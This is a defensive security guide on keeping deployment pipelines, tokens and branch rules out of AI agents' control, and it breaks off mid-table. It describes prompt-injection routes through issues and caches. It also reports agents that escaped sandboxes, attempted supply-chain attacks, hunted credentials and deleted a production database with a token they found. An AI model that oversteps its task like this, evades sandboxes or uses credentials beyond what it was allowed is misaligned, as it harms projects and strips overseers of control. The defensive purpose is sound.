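# Keeping build and deployment pipelines out of the control of AI agents

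## What a deployment pipeline can do, and how AI agents come within reach of it

A deployment pipeline is the automation that takes a change to a program's source code, builds and tests it, and releases the result to users. Software teams usually call it CI/CD, for continuous integration (building and testing each change) and continuous delivery or deployment (releasing it). To do this, the pipeline needs power over live systems. It can replace the running version of a website, or publish a package that thousands of other programs will install. AI agents, meaning language models that choose and carry out actions such as editing files or running commands, now work in repositories, the shared stores of a project's code and its history. A repository usually also holds the files that define the pipeline, so an agent with ordinary permission to edit code works alongside those files and sometimes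 edits them.

### From commit to production

For example, an online shop might keep its code in a repository called shop/web on the code-hosting service GitHub. The repository deploys to one cloud account, which holds the rented servers that run the shop. Two AI agents work in the repository. A coding agent takes on programming tasks and proposes changes. A second agent reads incoming issues, which are bug reports and requests that anyone can file, and labels them.

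Suppose a developer corrects how the checkout page displays a price. She saves the correction as a commit (a recorded set of edits) on her own branch and opens a pull request, which proposes merging her branch into main, the branch from which the shop deploys. Opening a pull request is an event that can start a workflow. GitHub's documentation for its pipeline service, GitHub Actions, describes a workflow as an automated process defined by a file in the repository. The file lists the events that start the workflow and the jobs it runs. Other events include a push of new commits, a new issue, a schedule and a manual command. In shop/web, the pull request starts a workflow with a single job, which tests the change.

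A job is a group of steps that run on one machine, the runner, so one step can use files that another left behind. GitHub supplies a fresh virtual machine for the run, though teams can attach their own machines. Each step is either a shell script or an "action", GitHub's word for a reusable component that somebody else may have written. The test job copies the code from the developer's branch, installs the libraries it needs and runs the tests. The tests and the installation scripts come from the branch itself, so whoever wrote the branch decides what the runner executes.

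GitHub also gives the job a repository token called GITHUB_TOKEN. This credential lets the job act on its own repository and expires when the job ends. The test job uses it to fetch the code, but a job can also use it to push commits, write comments or create releases if the workflow and the repository's settings grant those permissions. A stored secret is a credential that lasts much longer, such as the access key to a cloud account. An administrator saves it in the pipeline's settings, and a workflow passes it to a job by name. The test job in shop/web needs no stored secret and receives none.

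A colleague reads the correction and merges it. The merge changes main, and this new event starts the deploy workflow. A build job turns the source code into an artifact, here a container image (the program packaged with everything it needs to run). GitHub runs jobs in parallel by default, so the workflow declares that the deploy job depends on the build job. Once the build finishes, the deploy job takes the cloud key from the stored secrets, logs in to the shop's cloud account and replaces the old image with the new one.

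That last job has deployment rights, the power to change a running service or publish a package. In shop/web, a stored secret grants these rights. In other projects, they may come from the repository token, as when a project publishes packages to GitHub's own registry, or from a short-lived credential that the cloud issues through OpenID Connect after checking a signed statement of the job's identity. A job that holds deployment rights or can obtain them is a privileged job. GitLab, another code host, uses different names for the same parts. Its workflow file is .gitlab-ci.yml, its repository token is CI_JOB_TOKEN, and it keeps stored secrets as "CI/CD variables".

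### Where agents meet this path

Many agents run on a developer's machine, in the terminal or the code editor. Such an agent usually works under the developer's user account and can read whatever the developer can, such as a saved cloud login, the key used to push code, or a configuration file containing a database password. If the developer's login has permission to deploy to production, the agent can use it to do so without running a workflow, and no GitHub Actions setting can prevent this.

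In a hosted workspace, the agent works on a remote machine run by its vendor or the employer, without the developer's saved logins. It still needs a credential to push a branch and open a pull request, and a team may add others so that the program starts and the tests pass. The coding agent in shop/web works this way. What it can reach depends on those added credentials and on how the pipeline responds to its pull requests, since the test job runs code that the agent wrote.

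Agents also run inside pipeline jobs, as the issue-sorting agent does each time somebody files an issue in shop/web. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, collected 13,392 workflows of this general kind from 10,792 repositories. Agents in such workflows sort issues, review pull requests, modify code and help with releases, and they may inherit the job's copy of the code, the permissions of its token and any outside credentials it holds. GitHub's *Under the hood*, which describes the company's own design for running agents in pipelines, explains that this is because everything in an Actions run shares one trust domain by default, and every process on the machine can see the keys in environment variables and configuration files. This arrangement suits scripts that do the same thing every time, but an agent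 decides what to read and what to do with it while it runs.

### The two conditions

Keeping the pipeline out of an agent's control takes two conditions, and both must hold:

1. The agent cannot obtain deployment rights.
2. The agent cannot direct a job that has them.

An agent gains deployment rights when it gets a credential that carries them. It may find a cloud key in a file, start work under a login that can already deploy, or obtain a credential from the cloud on request. An agent can also direct a privileged job without holding any such credential, which makes this failure easier to overlook.

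Computer scientists call this weakness the confused deputy problem, in which a program with legitimate rights is led to use them for someone who lacks them. The programmer Norm Hardy named it in a 1988 article about an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare's compiler, the program that turned customers' source code into runnable software, had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Customers could tell the compiler where to put its debugging output. One customer gave the name of a file in that directory that held the company's billing records, and the compiler used its own permission to overwrite the file, which the customer never had permission to change.

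The deploy job in shop/web is a deputy of the same kind. It will use the cloud key to carry out whatever instructions it gets from the workflow file, the scripts that the workflow calls, the libraries that those scripts install, the artifact from the build job, and any text, such as a branch name, that a step inserts into a command. The coding agent writes to some of these in its normal work. If its change to the deploy script reaches main without anyone reading it, the job will execute that change with the shop's cloud key, and the cloud's log will show a normal deployment by an authorized job. Replacing the stored key with a short-lived credential does not help here, because the job would be entitled to that credential too. The problem is that the agent can change what a privileged job executes, and the remedy is to require a review that the agent cannot supply before its edits reach that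 job.

Deputies can also form a chain. Wang and colleagues analyze a workflow adapted from one in a public OpenAI repository. In one job, an agent reads the title and text of a new issue and returns a list of labels. A later job applies those labels, using its own permission to edit issues. Whoever wrote the issue can influence the later job through the list, even though the agent runs in a separate job. The worst result here is wrong labels, and the later job could limit the harm by accepting only labels from a fixed list.

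An attack on an agent is more serious when the pipeline it reaches publishes releases. Wang and colleagues cite a case that the security company Snyk analysed under the name Clinejection. An instruction planted in an issue steered an agent, and the attack then used the pipeline's cache (files that workflow runs save for reuse) to compromise a release workflow. This made it possible to publish a package without authorisation. The attack worked because the release workflow accepted files that less trusted workflow runs could alter, and keeping such caches away from release jobs blocks this route.

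### Outsiders' instructions and the agent's own initiative

An agent may misuse a pipeline because an outsider steered it or because it went beyond its task on its own. Restricting what the agent's account can do and what privileged jobs will accept helps in both cases, while restricting who can put text in front of the agent helps only in the first.

Prompt injection is text in an agent's reading material that the agent follows as an instruction. It works because a language model receives its task and the material it reads as one run of text, with no reliable marking of which words carry authority. An older attack on pipelines inserts an outsider's text into a shell command and works only if the shell can parse that text as code. Wang and colleagues point out that prompt injection depends on meaning instead, so a plain sentence in an issue may be enough. They assume an attacker who can only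 file issues, comment or submit pull requests, and who cannot edit workflow files, settings, protected branches or secrets. Under those limits, they confirmed 496 exploitable flaws in the workflows they collected.

GitHub's design starts from the assumption that an agent will try to read and write what it should not. Its engineers warn that an agent compromised by prompt injection and with access to a shell could search the machine for credentials and disclose them, even in a public issue or comment. Models are getting harder to fool. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust to prompt injection than the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Each attempt is therefore less likely to succeed, but in a repository like shop/web, an outsider can try again with every new issue they file.

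Evidence that agents overstep without an attacker is more recent. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes an internal model built to work on a problem for very long periods. In one evaluation, the model worked on a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was told to post its results only to Slack, the workplace chat service, but the benchmark's own rules ask participants to submit results as a pull request on GitHub. The model followed the benchmark's rules. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to block outside access, and then opened a public pull request. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them.

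How far this counts as unprompted is debatable, since a written instruction did ask for the pull request. But no attacker was involved, and the model had been explicitly told to do something else. OpenAI closed the request quickly, but other participants had already seen it, and a series of later record submissions cite it. The company also paused internal access to the model because of this and similar incidents. It restored limited access after adding a monitor that follows whole sessions, and reports no serious circumvention of safeguards since then.

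The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, encountered this problem in its own work in July 2026. Its staff had run one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. They found that in 10 of those runs, agents had taken a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people and organisations. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious episode, an agent tried to slip harmful code past the maintainers of an open-source project, whose code is public and which accepts contributions from strangers.

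For *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues then built a test for AISI based on incidents of this type. A supply-chain attack reaches its target through software that the target uses. The researchers generated 100 scenarios in which a model faces a hard cybersecurity challenge, previous attempts have failed, and internet access appears to be on by accident. Other language models simulated every response, so the model could not reach any real system or person. The researchers also switched off GPT-6 Astra's cyber classifiers, which OpenAI normally uses to block such activity.

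In the test's most severe outcome, a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outside project that the challenge did not cover. GPT-6 Astra did this in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.5 never did, though it faced fewer scenarios. The article calls these completed attacks, but Souly and colleagues count attempts, including those the simulated maintainer rejected. They also note that some runs reached their limit before this stage, so longer runs might have produced higher rates.

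AISI published excerpts of GPT-6 Astra's reasoning that include plans similar in some details to the situation in shop/web. The model planned to publish from a branch that nobody had reviewed by manually starting a project's publishing workflow. This is another example of the confused deputy, because the privileged job accepts any branch and so publishes unreviewed code under the project's name. The fix is to let the job run only from a protected branch.

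In the ten scenarios that had most often provoked trouble in early testing, GPT-6 Astra asked the operator to approve a specific action in 82% of runs. An automatic reply always told it to proceed on its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated that reply as permission. When the researchers added a sentence to the instructions saying that anything not listed was out of scope, the most severe outcome fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49.

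It is uncertain how much of this applies to a coding agent working on a web shop. The scenarios were hacking exercises, and the researchers regard the model's awareness of the simulation as the main limitation of their work. GPT-6 Astra sometimes justified its actions by saying that its surroundings were not real, though it also attacked targets that it had described as probably real. OpenAI's own tests were closer to everyday programming and had milder results. In a simulation built from more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour roughly half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol.

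Socket, a company that sells software security tools, reports 34 flags for GPT-6 Astra and 73 for its predecessor in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. GPT-6 Astra's count is about one flag in every 1,600 tasks, a rate at which a small team would rarely see one but a company that gives its agents thousands of tasks a week would see them regularly. One of the flagged cases involved changing a deployment script to bypass a production safeguard, and another involved extracting a service credential and using it to read Slack messages. GPT-6 Astra was flagged more often than its predecessor for searching out credentials, even though it had fewer flags in total.

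Difficulty alone also protects a pipeline less than it used to. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a December result from a simulated company network that AISI had built with serious defences and no deliberately planted vulnerabilities. GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra gained administrative control of their target in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had told the models to break in, so the result shows what they can do rather than what they are inclined to do. AISI had also disabled their safeguards and posted no defenders, and a misconfigured router gave them a better starting position than it intended. Even so, if an agent could reach a deployment credential only by a long and awkward route, the team should still assume the agent can obtain it.

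## Listing what the agent can reach and giving it its own account

In an inventory, the team checks every way each agent could cause a deployment, so that the team finds any open route before the agent does.

### Four routes to a deployment

An agent can obtain deployment rights by reading a stored credential or requesting a new one. It can also control a privileged job by changing what the job does, or by starting or approving a run.

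An agent can find stored credentials in configuration files, environment variables, saved logins and old commits. It can also use existing access to get new ones. For example, if a cloud session is open, the cloud's command-line tool can obtain fresh keys without asking for a password. The agent can change what a privileged job does by editing the workflow, a script or any other file the job uses. It can start a run by merging a change into main, using a manual trigger or repeating an old deployment, which could bring back a version with a known flaw.

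PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, lost its production database in 2026 when an AI agent deleted it using a stored credential. Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing* gives founder Jer Crane's account. An agent in the code editor Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, hit a credential error during routine work. It looked for another token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. It used that token to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider, that held the database and its backups. Crane had created the token to manage domain names and did not know that it could also delete volumes.

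Railway recovered the data and now holds such deletions for 48 hours so that customers can undo them, according to ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took*. The agent's reasons are less certain, because they come from an explanation it wrote when Crane questioned it afterwards. An inventory has to record what each credential permits, because a list of purposes would have shown only "domain names" for this token.

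The procedure has six steps:

1. List every agent. Look in the workflow files, in the code host's settings and on developers' machines. GitHub's list of installed apps is incomplete for this purpose. When a team enables Claude or Codex as a partner agent, GitHub installs an app for it and leaves that app out of the list, although the app's actions do appear in the audit log.
2. Write down which account each agent uses on the code host, at the cloud and at any package registry.
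3. List the files and environment variables that the agent can read, and look up what each credential among them permits.
4. List whatever would let the agent request another credential, such as a cloud session, an app's private key or a job's permission to ask for an ID token.
5. For each privileged job, list everything that it executes or installs, and mark what the agent can write.
6. For each privileged job, list the events that start it and the approvals that it waits for, and mark those that the agent can supply.

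A route counts as closed only if a permission blocks it or the agent lacks the credential. An instruction to the agent is not enough. Crane's agent was operating under written rules against destructive git commands, and in AISI's tests, a sentence limiting the scope of the task made the worst outcome less common but did not eliminate it.

Suppose the team behind shop/web has so far chosen the most convenient settings. The cloud key is a repository-level secret, which any workflow in the repository can name. The coding agent's access token can write code, pull requests and workflow files, and main has no branch rules. The issue-sorting job has a repository token that can edit issues and a key for the company that supplies the model. The inventory then looks like this:

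| Route | Coding agent, in a hosted workspace | Issue-sorting agent, in a pipeline job |
|---|---|---|
| Read a stored credential | Closed. The workspace holds the agent's access token and a password for a test database. | Closed. Neither the repository token nor the model key can deploy. |
| Request a new credential | Closed. The workspace has no cloud session and no app key. | Closed. The job has no permission to ask for an ID token. |
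| Change what a privileged job does | Open. The agent can edit the deploy script, or add a workflow that names the cloud key. | Open if the build job restores a cache that this job can write. |
| Start or approve a privileged run | Open. The agent can merge its own pull request, and the merge starts a deployment. | Closed, unless one of its labels sets the coding agent to work. |

The coding agent holds no cloud credential but can still deploy at any time. The issue-sorting agent's conditional entries depend on other parts of the system. The cache is the weakness behind the Clinejection case, and its remedy belongs with the other precautions for agents inside pipeline jobs. The label matters if the team tells the coding agent to start work on every issue marked "bug", because a stranger could then influence an agent with far wider permissions by filing an issue. GitHub describes the same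 kind of chain for Copilot automations, which start its coding agent on a schedule or after an event. By default, these automations ignore events from people without write access, and the team chooses which tools each one may use.

### Agents on developers' machines

If a developer at the shop who can deploy runs the coding agent in her own terminal, under her own login, all four routes are open to the agent at once.

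An agent running under a developer's account may find her cloud login, her push keys and an OAuth token, which lets a program act for her. GitHub's command-line tool stores such a token when she logs in through the browser. An OAuth app can reach every repository she can, within the broad categories of access she granted, and GitHub notes that its tokens stay valid until she revokes them. The agent can also use her open cloud session to get new credentials. Through her account, it can edit workflow files, approve a colleague's pull request, merge it and release a deployment waiting for her approval. If the agent controls her browser, it can use any page she is logged in to.

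GitHub's logs make this worse because they attribute every action to the user account that took it, so they show the same name whether the developer or her agent approved a change. A local agent is often the biggest security gap in a company that has carefully locked down its pipeline, because the pipeline's settings depend on only the developer using her account.

A developer can keep her logins away from the agent by running it somewhere that does not contain them. A separate user account on the same machine works if it cannot read her home directory or gain administrator rights. A container or virtual machine gives a clearer boundary. Docker's *Codex* guide, for example, describes running OpenAI's coding agent in a sandbox opened on one project directory, with a separately stored key for the model. The boundary fails if she shares her whole home directory with the container, or gives it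 access to the connection that lets programs use her SSH keys. It also fails if she gives the agent control of the container engine, because that usually amounts to control of the machine. She also needs to check the project directory, since developers often keep passwords in a configuration file beside the code.

The agent's environment should have no saved cloud account or session. If the agent must inspect cloud resources, it can have a separate read-only login to a test account. Hosted machines need the same check, because a cloud provider can attach a role to a machine and give that role's credentials to any program running on it. For GitHub, the agent needs an expiring token with narrow permissions instead of her own login.

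Agent software often adds limits of its own. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* distinguishes the sandbox, which determines what Codex can technically do, from the approval policy, which determines when it must ask first. OpenAI enforces requirements for its own staff that users cannot override. Its published example rules let Codex, without asking, view pull requests and inspect resources in Kubernetes, a system for running containers.

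These limits on commands are useful, but they don't reduce the permissions of the login the agent uses. The permitted inspection commands in Kubernetes can also display stored secrets if the developer's login has access to them. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* warns that code an agent generates can use the files, credentials and network around it, so tests and scripts need to be contained as well as the agent's own commands.

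An agent without production access cannot investigate a live fault directly, so somebody has to copy the relevant logs into its workspace. This limitation matters little for most programming tasks, because the agent needs only the code and the tests.

### Choosing an account and a token

The agent still needs an account to push branches and open pull requests. Commenting in ITPro on the PocketOS case, Aaron Rose of the security company Check Point argues that an agent needs a separate account with minimal rights and its own audit trail. On GitHub, a team can set this up with a bot user or a GitHub App. Many teams start instead with a personal token from a developer's account because it takes a few minutes to create.

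A bot user, which GitHub calls a machine user, is an ordinary user account that a team creates for automation. It needs its own credential, usually a fine-grained personal token, which is limited to chosen repositories and permissions. The team creates this token while logged in as the bot. A GitHub App is a registered program with its own identity. The team installs it on selected repositories and requests an installation token whenever the agent starts work.

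| Credential | Scope | Lifetime | Name in the audit trail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained token from a developer's account | Chosen repositories of one owner and chosen permissions, within the developer's own access | Set by the user; 30 days by default in GitHub's token templates, with no expiry as an option unless a policy forbids it | The developer |
| Fine-grained token from a bot user | The same choices, within the bot's access | The same | The bot user |
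| GitHub App installation token | The app's repositories and permissions, or a smaller set for each token | One hour | The app |

A developer's token can have permissions narrow enough to be safe, but the work an agent does with it appears under the developer's name. Imperial College London's *Service accounts* gives this as a reason to use a bot account, and also cites the damage a leaked personal token could do to everything its owner can reach.

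GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* explains that fine-grained tokens do not work for outside collaborators, who have access to an organisation's repository but are not members. A team that adds its bot user as an outside collaborator will have to use the older "classic" token, which reaches every repository that the account can. To use a fine-grained token, the bot needs full membership, which takes up a paid seat. Somebody also has to look after the bot's password and recovery details.

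An App avoids these problems and suits shop/web best. It uses no seat and keeps working when the person who installed it leaves. If the app's token leaks, GitHub will stop accepting it within an hour. Each token request should name the repositories and permissions the agent needs, because a request that names neither returns a token with everything the app has. Anyone who holds the app's private key can keep requesting new tokens, so the service that launches the agent should keep the key and pass only the token into the workspace.

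GitHub Apps can also act on behalf of a user. GitHub limits such an app to what both the app and the user may do, which is safer than an OAuth login, and marks the action as coming through the app. But the action still belongs to the user's account, which brings back the problem with approvals, so the coding agent should use the installation token. In GitLab, a project access token does a similar job. GitLab creates a bot user for it, limited to one project, with a role and an expiry date.

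### What the coding agent's token should allow

For shop/web, the following permissions let the agent do its work:

| Permission | Setting | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | Write | The agent pushes branches. The same permission allows merging, so main needs branch rules. |
| Pull requests | Write | The agent opens pull requests. The same permission allows it to approve other people's. |
| Issues | Read | The agent reads its tasks. |
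| Actions | Read | The agent sees test results. Write access would let it start and repeat runs. |
| Workflows | None | A changed workflow can run before anyone reviews it. |
| Secrets, environments and deployments | None | These control the release itself. |
| Administration | None | An administrator can remove the branch rules. |

Two of these permissions cover more than their names suggest. According to *Fine-grained repository permissions*, an unofficial reference list, "Actions" includes artifacts, caches and runners as well as workflow runs, and "Administration" includes access and rules as well as general settings.

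The right to edit workflow files deserves particular attention because a branch rule on main only controls what people can merge into main. A workflow can run on any branch, and when someone pushes to a branch, GitHub uses that branch's version of the workflow file. If the agent can add a workflow to its own branch, it can write a job that runs on every push, requests a stronger repository token and reads the cloud key from the repository's secrets, and that job could finish before a reviewer opens the pull request.

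GitHub treats the right to change workflow files as a separate permission and rejects a push that changes them if the app or fine-grained token lacks it. The permission is easy to grant by accident because GitHub's ready-made template for updating code and opening pull requests includes it, though the token's description has a note to remove it if it isn't needed. When shop/web needs a new workflow, the agent can propose the text in an issue or a pull request comment, and a developer can read it and commit it.

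Withholding the permission protects only the files in the workflows directory. The agent can still edit the scripts that a workflow calls and the tests that it runs. Jobs on unmerged branches therefore need to be harmless whatever those scripts contain, and the cloud key needs to be stored where those jobs cannot reach it. This storage matters more on GitLab, which has no separate permission for .gitlab-ci.yml, so anyone who can push a branch can change the pipeline there. A GitLab team can mark a CI/CD variable as protected, which keeps it from jobs on unprotected branches, or store the pipeline file in another project that the agent cannot write to.

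### Branch rules and code owners

Branch rules stop the agent from merging its own work. On main, the team requires every change to arrive through a pull request with at least one approval. It also sets GitHub to cancel approvals when new commits arrive and to require that someone other than the last person to push approve the final version. Otherwise, the agent could get a change approved and then add to it. Rules can exempt accounts on a bypass list, and no agent's account should be on it.

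One approval from any colleague is a weak check on a deploy script, which the colleague may not understand. Code owners deal with this. A file called CODEOWNERS matches paths in the repository to people or teams, and a branch rule can require an owner's approval for any change to those paths. Without that rule, GitHub only asks the owners for a review and does not wait for it. The shop's file might end with these lines:

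```
/.github/            @shop/release-reviewers
/deploy/             @shop/release-reviewers
/Dockerfile          @shop/release-reviewers
/package.json        @shop/release-reviewers
/package-lock.json   @shop/release-reviewers
```

The Dockerfile contains the instructions for building the container image, and the package files list the program's build commands and the exact libraries it installs. A change to any of these files can alter what the build job executes. If the team owns the lock file, it has to review every library update, which is tedious but guards against a common way for hostile code to get into a build.

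The .github directory holds the workflows and, in this repository, the CODEOWNERS file. GitHub applies the copy of CODEOWNERS on the branch receiving the change, so an agent cannot remove the review requirement from its own pull request by editing the file. But if a reviewer approved such an edit as minor cleanup, the next pull request would not need an owner's approval. The last matching line decides who owns a path, so a broad pattern added at the bottom can override the lines above it unnoticed. The team should have at least two members, since nobody can approve a pull request that they opened.

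GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* (2026) describes a newer control that requires a set number of approvals from a named team for chosen branches and file patterns. Administrators keep the rule in repository or organisation settings, not in a file that the agent can propose to change, and can apply it to many repositories at once. GitHub presents it as an addition to CODEOWNERS, which remains better for naming individuals and requesting optional reviews. For shop/web, the required reviewer rule is the better place for the lines that protect deployment, because editing it takes administrator rights.

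With these rules in force and the workflow permission removed, the coding agent can no longer merge a change alone or add a workflow that references the cloud key. Both of its open routes now depend on who approves its pull requests.

### Who counts as an independent reviewer

GitHub prevents people from approving their own pull requests by comparing the author's account with the reviewer's. This check is meaningless when an agent can use a person's account. Suppose the hosted coding agent opens a pull request under its app's name, and a second agent, on a developer's laptop, approves it with her login. The accounts differ, so GitHub accepts the approval although no person has read the change. The only reliable fix is to keep agents out of developers' accounts, because an agent's approval under a developer's login looks the same as the developer's own.

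Giving the agent its own account creates another gap, since a developer can ask the agent for a change and then approve the pull request it opens. Her approval counts because the agent is the author. If she had written the code herself, a colleague would have had to read it.

There is a reasonable case for allowing this. The developer did not write the code, so she can read it critically, and her review will catch many of the agent's mistakes. But the team loses protection against misuse of her account. Anyone who steals her login, or plants an instruction in the task she gives the agent, needs to get past only one person instead of the two the rule was meant to involve. She is also likely to judge the change by whether it does what she asked, and may pay less attention to an extra line in a build script.

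GitHub closes this gap for Copilot's coding agent by not counting an approval from the person who requested the work. For other agents, GitHub may have no record of who made the request. A team can then require two human approvals for changes to paths that affect deployment, so that at least one comes from someone who did not assign the task. Requiring two approvals everywhere would be simpler to explain but would slow down every small correction. A developer working alone has no second reviewer. Reading the changes carefully still protects her against the agent, but not against someone who takes over her account.

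Automated approvals also weaken the rule. The Open Source Security Foundation's *actions_can_approve_pull_requests* rates letting workflows approve pull requests as a high-severity mistake, because someone could write a workflow that approves their own change. GitHub has a setting that forbids this, and the team should check it in each repository.

Since September 2026, GitHub's AI reviewer, Copilot, can also give a pull request a required approval (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). The option is off by default, and administrators can limit it to particular file paths. New commits cancel the approval. A few days earlier, GitHub had extended automatic Copilot reviews to pull requests opened by bots, including its own coding agent.

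Copilot's approval of a pull request is not independent of the change, because Copilot reads the repository's review instructions from the branch under review. GitHub does this so that developers can test new instructions before merging them, but it also means that an agent that can edit the instruction files can influence its own reviewer. These files include AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md, which sit outside the .github directory and need their own lines in CODEOWNERS. On shop/web, Copilot's comments are welcome everywhere, since it may well find faults that a tired colleague would miss, but its approval should not count for workflows, build scripts or instruction files.

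The simplest safeguard is to require approval from a team that contains only people. Charlie Labs, which sells a coding agent, recommends this to its customers and notes that GitHub can require a team's approval only in repositories that belong to an organisation. Adding an agent's account to the team, even to save time, would defeat the safeguard.

### What Copilot, Codex and Claude Code provide

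GitHub's Copilot coding agent, now called Copilot cloud agent, has the most complete set of limits. It can reach only the repository in which it is working, according to Microsoft's *Agent execution limits and protections*. Within that repository, it can push to only one branch, and it cannot mark its pull request as ready for review, approve it or merge it. Only people with write access can give it work, and it never receives comments from anyone else. Its commits are signed, link to the session log and name the requesting developer as co-author. Restrictions on internet access and a filter for hidden text provide some protection against prompt injection, but the filter would not catch an instruction in visible text.

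By default, workflows do not run on Copilot's changes until someone with write access clicks a button to approve the run. GitHub tells that person to look closely at any changes to workflow files first. It is easy to approve too quickly, because developers usually want the test results before they read the code, and the developer who assigned the task can approve the run herself.

Administrators have been able to turn this approval off since March 2026. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) explains that the wait slows down teams that want immediate test results. On the settings page, GitHub warns that unreviewed code may then gain write access to the repository or reach its secrets. In shop/web, the approval must stay on as long as the cloud key is a repository-level secret. Once no job on an unmerged branch can obtain the key or a powerful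 repository token, the team can reasonably turn the approval off.

Codex and Claude can run in the same place as Copilot. GitHub offers both as partner agents, still in public preview, and applies the same protections and limitations to them. A team that starts them from GitHub therefore gets the single-branch limit, the held workflows and the rule about the requester's approval.

OpenAI also runs Codex in its own cloud. A setup phase installs what the project needs, and then the agent starts, with no internet access by default. OpenAI removes stored secrets before the agent starts. Ordinary environment variables remain, according to OpenAI's *Cloud environments*, so a key saved as a variable instead of a secret stays readable for the whole task. The setup scripts receive the secrets, so if those scripts come from the repository or install libraries that it lists, they need the same owners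 as the build scripts.

Anthropic's terminal agent, Claude Code, and the local version of Codex use whatever logins are in the developer's environment. GitHub's limits on partner agents do not apply to them there. The team can check which account an agent uses, wherever it runs, by having it open a harmless test pull request. The pull request should show the agent's own account as the author, and approval from the developer who asked for the change should not be enough to merge it.

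## How OpenID Connect gives a pipeline job a short-lived credential

Branch rules now stop the coding agent from merging its own work, but shop/web still keeps its cloud key in the repository's secrets, and a copy of that key works from any machine until somebody revokes it. The team can replace the key with OpenID Connect (OIDC), a standard that lets one system verify identity statements signed by another. GitHub signs an ID token, a short statement about the deploy job, and the cloud checks it and gives the job a temporary credential. Accepting ID tokens from the pipeline's host in place of a stored secret is called federation.

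### The exchange, step by step

Before the first deployment, an administrator registers GitHub as a system whose ID tokens the cloud account may accept. She then writes a trust policy, which determines which claims (fields in the token) qualify for which access. The policy belongs to a role, a set of cloud permissions with no password or key of its own. The shop's deploy role can replace the container image and do little else.

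In the workflow file, the deploy job needs a permission called `id-token: write`:

```
jobs:
  deploy:
    needs: build
    environment: production
    permissions:
      id-token: write
      contents: read
```

The word "write" is misleading. GitHub's *OpenID Connect reference* explains that the setting only lets a job fetch an ID token and gives it no write access to anything else. What the job can then change depends on what the cloud gives it in return. Each deployment goes through five steps:

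1. GitHub starts the job and puts two values in its environment variables, a web address and a request credential. The Go library pkg.go.dev's *actionsoidc* (2026) documents the same pair for Forgejo, another code host.
2. A step in the job, usually a login action from the cloud provider, sends the request credential to that address. It also names the audience, meaning the service that will receive the token.
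3. GitHub fills in the claims from its own record of the run, signs the token with a private key and returns it.
4. The step passes the ID token to the cloud. The cloud checks the signature against GitHub's public key, then the issuer, the audience and the expiry time, and compares the claims with the trust policy.
5. If every check succeeds, the cloud returns a temporary credential for the deploy role, and the job uses it as it used the stored key before.

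The signature proves that GitHub issued the token and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the token came from the shop. Everyone on github.com shares one issuer, so a stranger's repository can also obtain a correctly signed token, and only the claims distinguish it from the shop's. This is why Google Cloud's *Configure Workload Identity Federation with deployment pipelines* calls for a condition on the claims when tokens come from GitHub, but not when they come from Azure DevOps, which gives each customer a separate issuer address.

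### What the ID token contains

Here is a shortened ID token from the shop's deploy job. The job specifies a deployment environment called production, a target with its own secrets, permitted branches and required approvals.

```
{
  "iss": "https://token.actions.githubusercontent.com",
  "aud": "https://github.com/shop",
  "sub": "repo:shop@1234/web@5678:environment:production",
  "repository": "shop/web",
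  "ref": "refs/heads/main",
  "event_name": "push",
  "workflow_ref": "shop/web/.github/workflows/deploy.yml@refs/heads/main",
  "actor": "maria-shop",
  "runner_environment": "github-hosted",
  "iat": 1791367200,
  "exp": 1791367500
}
```

| Claim | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `iss` | The issuer, which is the system that signed the token. |
| `aud` | The audience. By default, GitHub enters the address of the repository's owner, but a step can ask for a different value. |
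| `sub` | The subject, which is the main claim used to identify the job. |
| `repository` | The repository in which the workflow is running. |
| `ref` | The branch or tag that triggered the run. |
| `event_name` | The event that triggered the run. A merge into main counts as a push. |
| `workflow_ref` | The workflow file, and the branch that supplied this version of it. |
| `actor` | The account that started the run, here the colleague who merged the pull request. |
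| `runner_environment` | Whether GitHub or the team supplied the machine. |
| `iat`, `exp` | The times of issue and expiry, in seconds since the start of 1970. |

GitHub builds the subject from other facts about the job. If the job names an environment, the subject ends with that name. Otherwise, it ends with `pull_request` if a pull request started the run, or with the branch or tag if not. The shop's token therefore has no branch in its subject, although the branch still appears in `ref`.

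The numbers after the @ signs are permanent IDs for the owner and the repository. The older format contains only the names, as in `repo:shop/web:environment:production`. If the shop gave up its account name, somebody else could register it, create a repository called web and obtain tokens with the same subject. GitHub uses the new format for repositories created, renamed or transferred after 15 July 2026 and lets older ones opt in, as shop/web has done (GitHub, 2026). A team that opts in must update its trust policy to match, or the cloud will reject its next deployment.

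Of these values, an agent can choose only the audience, because GitHub fills in the rest. PyPI's *Security model and considerations* notes that any workflow with the ID-token permission can request a token for any audience. Checking the audience stops a service from accepting a token meant for another service, but it does not help identify which job requested the token.

The token's claims also don't record who wrote the code that the job is running or which step requested the token. The most specific identifier is `check_run_id`, a claim that GitHub (2025) added to tie a token to the exact job.

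### Three lifetimes

The exchange involves three credentials, and each one expires separately.

| Credential | Use | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Request credential | Obtains ID tokens for the job | GitHub's reference gives no figure, so the team should assume it lasts as long as the job |
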